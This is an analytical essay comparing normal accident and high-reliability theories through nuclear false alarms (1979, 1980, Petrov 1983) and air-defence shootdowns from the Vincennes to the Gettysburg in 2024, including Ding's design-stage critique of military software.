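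According to Brown, less than six minutes passed between the first alarm and a firm judgement that it was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. In that time, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president on board.

Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert, whereas PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* states that Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings.

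Engineers had written the simulation to look like an attack, so the numbers on the screen gave officers little reason for doubt. The second path from the sensors provided the buffer. The timing may also have helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says low tension made officers sceptical from the start. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan less than two months later, and officers might have doubted the same display less after that.

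### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD sent the other posts a continuous message so they could tell whether the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, according to the official investigation, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody raised an alert. The next episode lasted 33 minutes. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it from several official documents that differ in places.

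| Time on 3 June (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| About 2:29 | SAC's display clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
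| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Officers told Hart and Goldwater that they had recognised the data as false within minutes because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers didn't develop as they would in an attack, and different posts had different numbers. Shortly after the first conference began, the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed already. The randomness of the fault helped the officers, because if the chip had sent the same plausible number to every post, they would have had only the sensor data as evidence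 against it.

NORAD's staff could not see any of these missiles because their own display received its data by another route. This was the missing monitor Perrow had noticed.

Three days later the false warnings came back. NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault, and had installed software to catch it. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the software failed to catch the fault. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD formally denied an attack after three and a half minutes, but SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

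Podvig finds much of this hard to justify, because if NORAD had judged the data false by 2:40, it had no reason to bring in senior commanders at 2:49. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the threat assessment conference meant to do this also set off preparations of its own, and an aircraft took off as a result.

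Podvig attributes the delays to checklists that did not cover what to do when nobody trusted the display. He adds that if an AI program had produced the warning, calling NORAD might not have resolved anything, because the staff there might not have known how the program reached its result.

### Petrov's five missiles

Soviet officers faced a harder problem in 1983, because this time the error began with the sensors. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a time of high tension over new American missiles in Europe. Just after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a missile-warning bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

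Petrov reported the alarm to his superiors as false. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radars would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, but they showed nothing.

His distrust was well informed. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time adjusting the warning software. The system had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. The case gives high-reliability theorists a strong example of expertise counting for more than the machine's output, although the Soviet command had also relied on a system that its own specialist did not trust.

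Petrov's reasoning about numbers would not have been enough to show that the American alarms were false. An operator could have used it to dismiss the two missiles that first appeared on 3 June 1980, but not the 200 that replaced them 18 seconds later. The 1979 simulation showed a mass attack from the outset.

Popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war probably overstate his role. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time also called for firing back only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. But nobody knows, and Petrov did not know at the time, what those centres would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

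### When a safeguard creates the danger

Sagan's chapter on redundancy deals with a B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule air base in Greenland on 21 January 1968 with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Thule had one of the main missile-warning radars. If contact with the radar was lost, commanders would not know whether Soviet missiles had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. SAC therefore kept a bomber circling nearby as a backup to the warning system, so that its crew could check on the base.

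According to an account of the crash on the website of PS Audio, an audio company, the navigator's rubber cushions blocked a heating vent and caught fire. The aircraft lost all power and, after the crew bailed out, hit the ice seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan asked what commanders would have concluded if the bomber had hit the radar station, or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion. They would have lost the radar and the aircraft watching it at the same moment, much as they would at the start of a Soviet attack. The backup could therefore have caused a false alarm and removed the means of checking it. This would have taken worse luck than the crew had, and the bombs' designers had worked to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. But the chip failure of 1980 did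 cause false alarms, again through a safeguard, because the false numbers travelled in a message meant to test the lines.

Sagan later extended the argument to the guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists the three ways Sagan thinks backups can fail: common-mode failure; social shirking, where people make less effort because they expect somebody else to catch a mistake; and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they have extra protection.

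Shirking can make two officers less reliable than one. Suppose an officer checking alone misses one error in 1,000, but when a second officer joins, both relax and each misses one in 20. If their lapses are independent, they will both miss one error in 400. The pair does worse than the single officer whenever each misses more than about one error in 32.

NORAD's record fits parts of this argument. Officers at the other posts dismissed false computer data so reliably that nobody counted the incidents, and the faults stayed hidden. On 6 June, engineers ran equipment they knew was faulty while it could still send warnings to SAC, presumably because they trusted the people who would receive them.

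Some specialists think Sagan's argument about redundancy goes too far. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security force as its managers added guards, and the results supported only two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, complained that an earlier article in the same journal had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan on the central point that guards affect one another's performance and so do not behave like duplicate machine parts.

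The false alarms are the best evidence for redundancy, because the duplicate path from the sensors exposed the errors in both 1979 and 1980. That path bypassed NORAD's computers and could do little harm if it failed. Failures of the Thule bomber and the line-check message were more dangerous, because the bomber carried hydrogen bombs and the message could imitate an attack. Whether a backup makes a system safer depends on what it shares with the system it checks and on what happens when the backup fails.

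### Blame, secrecy and repairs

After the 1979 alarm, Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. The Air Force also built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress. Neither measure could have prevented the false warnings of 1980, which began in communications equipment. This supports the modest version of Perrow's claim, because the next failure had a different source.

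Sagan argues that officials blamed a tape and a chip to avoid admitting faults in the design. GAO's auditors partly support him. They called the failures preventable and attributed the June alarms to software that did too little to check outgoing messages. The chip also does not fully explain the alarms. Podvig points out that replacing zeros with 2s cannot produce the 9,000 missiles that appeared at the Maryland post on 28 May, or the six that the Pentagon's display showed on 6 June. Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again.

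Brown wrote that the department would be "brutally honest internally" but would make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity". High-reliability theorists recommend candour inside an organisation, and Brown did tell Carter that he considered the situation very serious. But secrecy can keep people in charge from knowing what they need to know. Blair (2014), a specialist in nuclear command, writes that even presidents and defence secretaries were often unaware of how many dangers there were. Secrecy also misled the Soviet Union. In 1979 the New York Times reported, citing official sources, that the alarm had not been urgent enough to tell senior leaders. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then complained to Carter, worried most by the idea that American leaders had not known.

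The organisation did learn some things between the two years. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, and the president's command aircraft taxied but did not take off. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the line-check message and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' first. These were good repairs that addressed the design as well as the chip, but GAO reported in 1985 that "the false events have not stopped", and that the computers at the different posts still did not process data identically.

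### What would refute either theory?

Hart and Goldwater made the high-reliability argument 13 years before Sagan's book. They wrote that "the total system worked properly", because people corrected the machines and took no irreversible steps. Brown had reached the same conclusion in 1979, when he told Carter that the system corrected errors before they cascaded.

The American arrangements also partly answer Perrow's dilemma about command. A duty officer at SAC could order crews to start their engines without asking anyone, because that step was urgent and reversible, but only the president could order an attack, which was irreversible. On priorities, the evidence favours Sagan. SAC started engines on ambiguous data because it cared more about saving its bombers from a surprise attack than about avoiding a false alert.

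Sagan replies that the alarms stayed harmless partly by luck. Officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or come during a political crisis. The conference figures allow a rough estimate of how likely the first case was. Sensors picked up a possible threat 147 times in 547 days. If those detections came at random times, the chance of one occurring during a 33-minute false alarm was about 0.6 per cent. The danger would be greater in a crisis, since both sides would be moving forces and officers would be more willing to believe a warning.

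Soviet officers might also have reacted to the American response. In 1980, reporters asked whether a Soviet crew might set off a chain reaction if it saw American forces go on alert. A defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The political scientist Paul Bracken, quoted by the Council for a Livable World, described the two countries' warning networks as a single "tightly coupled system".

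The absence of an accidental nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk is low. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the risk of accidental war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be about 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 93 per cent. The absence of war therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only about two. It also does not rule out a constant risk of nearly 4 per cent a year at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The evidence may also be biased towards survival, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

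A normal accident theorist can thus always answer that the accident has not happened yet. High-reliability theorists can likewise decide after a disaster that the organisation was never highly reliable. Near misses do not settle the dispute, since each side can claim them as evidence. Sagan counts the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as failures that individual good sense happened to contain. High-reliability theorists would say that the good sense of officers the Air Force had paid to train is part of the system.

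Both theories become testable if their supporters make predictions about events that happen often. High-reliability theory implies that a given kind of failure should stop recurring and that crews should correct successive alarms faster. Normal accident theory implies that unfamiliar failures should keep occurring and that safeguards should cause some of them. The few events available fit each theory's predictions fairly well. SAC stood down after 17 minutes on 6 June, compared with 33 on 3 June, but the fault was of a new kind and came through a safeguard.

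### Attempts to move past the dispute

Jos Rijpma, a Dutch political scientist, proposed in 1997 that researchers combine the theories and ask how each reliability practice changes complexity and coupling. A backup may loosen coupling by providing another way to reach a goal, but also add complexity by making the system harder to understand. NORAD's duplicate paths did both, giving officers the evidence to dismiss the alarms but also allowing four command posts to look at four different pictures. Rijpma's approach suits these cases well, but it does not predict which effect will be larger.

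Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) reject the idea that reliability amounts to safety. A component can work as its designers intended and still contribute to an accident. SAC's crews were reliable on 3 June because they reached their aircraft promptly, and they would have done so for any false alarm. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, conclude that the findings of high-reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

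Leveson's group treats safety as a problem of control. They argue that engineers should state the conditions a system must never violate, then give somebody the information and authority to enforce them. For NORAD, one such condition would be that posts display only missiles that a sensor has reported. Nobody could enforce it in June 1980, because the equipment did not compare outgoing messages with incoming data and the staff could not see what they were sending. NORAD's repairs added the comparison and let staff see the outgoing messages. This approach gives engineers more to do than either older theory, but it still depends on them thinking of the right conditions beforehand.

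### What the minutes were worth

| Alarm | First grounds for doubt | Judgement that it was false | Action in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Within 1 minute | 6 to 8 minutes | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
| 3 June 1980 | Within 3 minutes | 15 minutes, though the alert lasted 33 | Bomber crews started engines, and an airborne command post took off after the judgement |
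| 6 June 1980 | Within minutes | 3½ minutes, though the alert lasted 17 | Bomber crews started engines |
| 26 September 1983 | Almost at once | Minutes, with radar confirmation later | The alarm went up the chain of command |

A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to travel between the two countries, so the officers could correct each of these errors before a real attack would have landed. Submarines close to the coast left them much less time. A 1960s radar network gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from there, and officers in 1979 needed roughly that long to be sure that there were no missiles.

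In 1980, SAC ordered crews to start their engines two minutes after the first false display, a minute before NORAD gave the all-clear. The order did no harm because the crews could switch the engines off. In *On the Brink*, a later review essay, Sagan argues that no sensible nuclear policy requires keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch. Lower readiness would leave more time between a warning and an irreversible step.

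Software could have done some of the checking that took the officers minutes. A program that compared outgoing warnings with sensor data would have caught the errors of June 1980 in a fraction of a second, and NORAD later installed one. Such a program would not have helped Petrov, because the satellites themselves had reported the launches. He needed a second kind of sensor, such as radar, but radar could rule out a launch only after a real missile would have had time to rise above the horizon. If Petrov's superiors had needed a final answer within one minute, that evidence would not yet have existed, however fast their computers were.

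## Air-defence shootdowns from the Vincennes to the Gettysburg

The officers who dismissed the false nuclear alarms had several minutes, a second set of sensor data and responses they could reverse. Air-defence crews may have only a minute or two, and they cannot undo a missile hit. The two sets of cases are also selected for opposite outcomes, because the false alarms are cases in which people caught the error in time, while a shootdown happens only after every check has failed.

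### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft by radar and guides missiles against them. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

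General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the naval inquiry. Their comments in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) give several measures of how much time the crew had.

| Period before the decision to fire | Length |
|---|---|
| From the first radar detection | 7 minutes 5 seconds |
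| From when the captain learned of a possible threat | About 4 minutes |
| From the aircraft's approach to within ten miles | Less than 1 minute |
| From the first report that it was descending | 20 to 30 seconds |

*Machine Failing* gives four minutes as the time from the aircraft's appearance on radar, but Crist's figures suggest that the total was longer and that four minutes was only the time Captain Will Rogers had. He spent much of it dealing with the speedboats and a fouled gun.

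The mistake began with identification friend or foe (IFF), the electronic query and reply by which a weapon system recognises friendly aircraft. The crew expected Iranian fighters to reply in one mode and airliners in another. Flight 655 replied correctly as an airliner. But at least once, an operator also received a military reply with a code that American intelligence linked to F-14s. He had aimed his query at the airfield, and it stayed pointed there as the airliner flew away. The military reply probably came from an aircraft on the ground and reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions.

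The false reading came from an interaction of the kind Perrow describes, between a shared airfield, the weather and a setting the operator had not changed. The label "F-14" remained even though the reading never recurred.

The second mistake was simpler. The petty officer who coordinated information about aircraft began calling out that the airliner was descending and gaining speed, although Aegis correctly recorded it climbing. The senior air-warfare officer, who sat next to Rogers, passed this on as fact. According to Crist, the officer would have seen the altitude increasing if he had glanced at the console in front of him. He told the inquiry, "I had no reason to doubt them."

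Such a look takes a second or two, so lack of time doesn't fully explain why the error survived. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not establish that they had reached this view independently. If they were repeating what they had heard from the petty officer, who was shouting by the end, their agreement added little evidence.

### Why the crew reported a descent

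Crist accepted the view of two medical specialists that fatigue and stress had distorted the petty officer's judgement. The specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to that expectation. *Machine Failing* mentions another possibility, that the petty officer mistook the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude.

A third explanation is that a reassigned track number led Rogers to receive information about the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, while a nearby American frigate, the Sides, tracked it as 4131. Aegis matched both numbers to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and gave 4474 to an American jet far away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. That described the jet,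 which was landing on an aircraft carrier, while Flight 655 was climbing at about 360 knots.

*The Vicennes incident*, a study that used the inquiry's unclassified data, treats the track-number swap as one possible source of the confusion. The swap explains the answer Rogers received well, but it explains the petty officer's repeated warnings only if he was also reading the data for 4474, and Crist believed that the petty officer's display would have shown a steady climb. If the swap did mislead the crew, it is a very good example of a normal accident, because two ships' systems were sharing data as intended. However, an alert that a track number had been reassigned would have been an easy precaution.

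Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could attack whether or not it was climbing. It was heading for the ship, had come from a military airfield and had not answered the warnings. Even without the F-14 label, the crew would have kept it classed as "unidentified assumed hostile".

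If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude would not have saved the airliner. The greater danger was that the crew would fire if time ran out before they identified the aircraft. NORAD's officers could leave a doubtful warning unresolved because the country's forces did not have to fire. Rogers believed he had to fire before the aircraft came much closer, so any delay in identifying it increased the risk to the passengers.

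### The ship that got it right

Rogers used the time he had. His air-warfare officer wanted to engage at 20 miles, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from an attacking fighter. The crew broadcast warnings on the civil and military emergency frequencies. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, notes that once the crew had settled on an F-14, they addressed their calls to an "Iranian F-14" on the military frequency alone. The misidentification therefore weakened a check that could have exposed it. Someone also looked through a list of airline flights but missed Flight 655. Rogers acknowledged a suggestion that the aircraft might be commercial but did not pursue it.

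Before the battle, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which put a less experienced officer in charge of the team that tracked aircraft. Crist concluded that the change removed a double check on the team's information, though he thought Rogers could not have foreseen this.

The Sides, a few miles away, had simpler equipment, but its captain correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture than he did, so he did not transmit his assessment to its captain. Sagan warned of this kind of shirking in redundant systems, although here it came more from respect for better equipment than from laziness.

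Rochlin, one of the founders of high-reliability theory, argues that the Vincennes and the Sides faced "precisely the same circumstances" and that only the high-technology Vincennes failed. That overstates the similarity, because the Vincennes was in a gunfight and turning so hard that books flew around its combat centre. Rochlin accepts that the Sides was under less pressure but rejects stress as an excuse, arguing that a warship that can't function in a confused battle is a failure as a weapon.

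Rochlin's comparison with aircraft carriers is more persuasive. On a carrier, one tactical officer builds a picture of the battle from many sources. On the Vincennes that officer had become one source among several, and the captain's main task was to decide whether to release a largely automatic weapon. Rochlin thought the shootdown might never have happened without Aegis. Although he is a high-reliability theorist, his view here is close to Perrow's, because he faults the way the designers divided the work between people and computers.

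### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes got the aircraft's altitude wrong, although the ship's computers had it right. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Army's Patriot air-defence batteries trusted computers that were wrong. Such trust is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine has not flagged.

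| Date | Aircraft | Main fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | British Tornado | A battery classified it as a missile that homes in on radars | A Patriot missile killed both crew |
| 25 March | American F-16 | A Patriot radar locked on to it | The pilot fired on the battery, with no casualties |
| 2 April | American F/A-18 | Patriot radars produced a false missile track | A Patriot missile killed the pilot |

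The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. Patriot had misclassified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, which would have been heading for the battery itself, so waiting seemed dangerous. IFF should have cleared the aircraft, but Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in training exercises. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. Testers had also found that the software could mistake an aircraft for a radar-homing missile, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught crews about it.

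The F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory better. When several Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to create a false ballistic missile track. In Scharre's account, the crew was then ordered to ready its launchers as a precaution. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers removed the last barrier to firing, and the battery fired without anyone deciding to shoot.

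The F-16 incident was an unplanned clash between two systems on the same side. The radar's lock looked like an attack to the pilot, who fired a missile at the battery. If both weapons had been automatic, no one on either side would have had even the few seconds the pilot had to doubt the warning.

High-reliability theorists can point out that the Patriot crews were inexperienced and relied heavily on the software's output. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over firing. This would have helped most in the F/A-18 case, where an approval step would at least have required someone to decide to fire. It would have helped less with the Tornado, because with a minute to decide and no working IFF, the crew had little to go on except the false classification.

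### How often Patriot was wrong

Some accounts give Patriot's record as two mistakes in 11 engagements, others as three in 12. The second count includes the incident in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. In both counts, the other nine engagements were against Iraqi missiles. Two in 11, or 18 per cent, better describes how often Patriot fired at the wrong target. *Machine Failing* uses three in 12, or 25 per cent, which also reflects the danger that friendly aircraft posed to the batteries.

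Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Both this rate and the 18 per cent figure are correct. The rate sounds far safer because there were far more friendly flights than Iraqi missiles.

Suppose Patriots had two million encounters with friendly aircraft, in line with the Defense Science Board's estimate, and that a battery wrongly fired in one encounter in a million. The expected number of wrong shots would be two. Set beside nine genuine targets, those two make up

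2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

of all engagements. To bring the share of wrong shots down to 1 per cent with the same nine targets, the error rate would have to fall about 22-fold, to one in 22 million encounters.

No ordinary trial could demonstrate such a rate. A commander who hears that a system errs once in a million encounters may also trust it too much when it proposes to fire, since the chance that it is wrong at that point may be nearly one in five. But if an enemy launches 500 missiles instead of nine, the same two errors make up only 0.4 per cent of the shots, and a crew that doubts every warning could let real missiles through.

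### The Gettysburg, December 2024

Scharre had held up the crews of the Navy's Aegis ships as a model of reliability, in contrast to Patriot's crews. Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, one of those ships, the Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, commanded the air defence of the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, which was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen. Its crew mistook the returning aircraft for Houthi anti-ship missiles.

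Most of the following timeline comes from the Navy's investigation, as described in Air Force Times and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Time on 21 December (Greenwich) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group attacks Houthi targets, without the Gettysburg having taken part in the planning |
| 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, through which ships and aircraft share their positions, is down |
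| Later that evening | The Houthis respond earlier than expected, and commanders reassign strike aircraft to air defence |
| Shortly before the shooting | The Gettysburg limits its radar coverage while its helicopter lands |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two Super Hornets |
| The next five minutes, almost | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

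Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile struck, and both survived. The second jet's crew had their hands near the ejection handle when the motor of the missile fired at them burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this missile deactivated before impact. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

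The ship should have had several ways to recognise the jets. But Link 16 and IFF had both been failing intermittently for weeks, and the radar on the Hawkeye early-warning aircraft overhead had problems too. None of these faults had to be fatal on its own. However, the operators had just come on watch and did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. Observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which made them more likely to see an unidentified aircraft as hostile. Like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, IFF misled people because they believed it was working. If they had known it was broken, they would have had no reason to treat a missing reply as a sign of a hostile aircraft.

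The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given everything the captain could have known. They also thought that people at several levels could have prevented it. By Perrow's narrow definition, this rules out a normal accident. But he would recognise the combination of several small faults, a late change of plan, and a helicopter landing that happened to reduce the radar coverage when the crew most needed it. He would also warn that each omission is easier to identify afterwards.

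The events after the first shot are harder to excuse. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the display had earlier shown as a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to The War Zone, the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The two launches came about a minute apart. At that rate, nearly five minutes without an order left time for four or five more. Correcting the error took several times as long as the interval between launches, even though people recognised the likely error almost at once.

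The people who suspected friendly fire that night had information, but they had no means of stopping the missiles as effective as a junior sailor's right to halt flying on a carrier. Holding fire was also riskier than stopping a landing, because real Houthi weapons had just been in the air. An order to hold fire only on those particular tracks would have been much less risky.

### Do the Aegis crews refute high-reliability theory?

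The Gettysburg lacked several of the conditions that reliability had depended on in the Berkeley studies. It had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. An official complained to investigators that the group had never had time to find out what did not work and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little integrated training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members challenging a decision they think is wrong.

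High-reliability theorists can therefore reply that this was not a highly reliable organisation at the time. They could have identified the missing condition before the accident, so the reply does not depend on hindsight. The Navy knew how many days the ships had spent together, and Rochlin's group had already watched a carrier crew take greater risks after a shortened workup in the 1980s. The theory predicts that such a crew is more likely to fail, and the Gettysburg shootdown is consistent with that prediction.

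The case counts more heavily against the idea that a commander can judge by reputation which crews are safe. The Gettysburg's crew belonged to the community that Scharre admired, but they had not trained enough with the ships and aircraft around them. Reliability on one ship does not guarantee reliability across a strike group. The group's higher command missed this as well. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who led American naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from faulty equipment and inexperience. He thought a better assessment "would have inspired a questioning attitude".

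One shootdown is also a poor measure of the whole Aegis fleet. More than 30 American warships had taken part in sustained combat, and the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023. A single shootdown in that period is compatible with very good performance on most nights and with Perrow's claim that serious accidents will eventually happen. The record does not support treating good crews as a substitute for an effective way to stop firing.

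### Ding's third explanation

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that both schools begin their analysis too late because they study how an organisation runs its software after delivery. By then, in his view, officials and contractors have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90 per cent of those decisions in the earliest design stage.

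The Pentagon has traditionally bought software by the "waterfall" method. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will operate it don't try it until near the end. Ding argues that, without operators trying early versions, designers may produce confusing displays and miss dangers that operators would have spotted. When operators do report a danger in final tests, he adds, the design may be too expensive to change.

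His clearest example is a Patriot battery that failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud in February 1991. The Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for so long that its software had lost precision. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but did not hurry to install it because they assumed crews would restart the computer more often. Perrow's theory adds little here because the fault was understood. Talking to a few operators might have exposed the false assumption.

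Ding's account of the Vincennes relies on Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis. In the mid-1970s Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but his managers refused. Operators therefore had to compare successive readings during a battle to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

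After the shootdown, Crowe suggested that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display. Jaffe had asked for almost the same thing more than a decade earlier, which is strong evidence that at least one warning had gone unheeded. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays. Other evidence of poor design predates the accident, so it is less open to hindsight bias. Government auditors who did interviews between September 1987 and March 1988 found that Aegis crews in sea tests could guess the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks.

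But the display cannot explain why the Vincennes in particular shot down an airliner, because other Aegis ships used the same design. The surface battle, the reshuffled team and the unchecked report do more to explain that. Ding's explanation is most useful for explaining why an ordinary human lapse was so likely to go uncorrected.

Patriot fits Ding's theory best. The Defense Science Board said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the known IFF weakness. Ding argues that Raytheon, the main contractor, which won a contract to modernise the software in 1985, built what the specifications required and left crews to manage the remaining problems. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, remembered an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding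 accepts that the false missile tracks in the F/A-18 case were much harder to foresee.

He also applies the theory to the destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy had replaced mechanical steering controls with touch screens without consulting its own specialists in how people use equipment. The captain didn't fully understand some automated functions, so he often ran the steering in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards. The case is a problem for high-reliability theorists too, because letting experienced people depart from standard procedure made the ship less safe. They could not see what the software was protecting them from.

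### Testing Ding on a case he did not choose

The Gettysburg is a fairer test, because Ding published his theory before the Navy released its findings. Some of the evidence supports him. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and the service has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes continuing problems in fiscal 2025 with the stability of Aegis display software and the reliability of its radar, and repeats the previous year's recommendation to fix them. The tests it covers did not examine the Gettysburg's failure.

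Other evidence implicates the organisation at sea. The Gettysburg's crew had seen IFF fail repeatedly, so contractors had not hidden the danger from them. Within the Navy, however, people did not report the faults properly up the chain of command, the strike group left them largely unaddressed, and the outgoing watch did not make sure the next one knew about them. The same Navy officers say contractors then corrected the software quickly, though the officers had an interest in presenting the repairs as a success. Ding can explain why the crew had unreliable equipment, but high-reliability theory better explains why those on watch fired without knowing it was unreliable.

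The Berkeley group selected organisations known for success, and Ding's evidence has the opposite weakness. Three of his four cases are accidents involving software built by the waterfall method, and he does not compare them with waterfall systems that ran safely. His one contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, for which the Air Force used planning software from Kessel Run, its own software team. When the number of flights overloaded the program, developers consulted its users and installed several fixes within 12 hours.

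The Kabul operation is evidence that close contact with users can help developers correct software faster. It is much weaker evidence about weapons, because it lasted only 17 days and a planning error would have left an aircraft without a tanker rather than caused a missile to be fired at it. Frequent updates can also introduce faults, as when a CrowdStrike update crashed its customers' computers. Ding himself doubts that continuous delivery of new software would suit nuclear command. Involving operators early in the design doesn't carry the same risk, and the Vincennes and Patriot cases support this part of his proposal most strongly.

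### The losses of 2026

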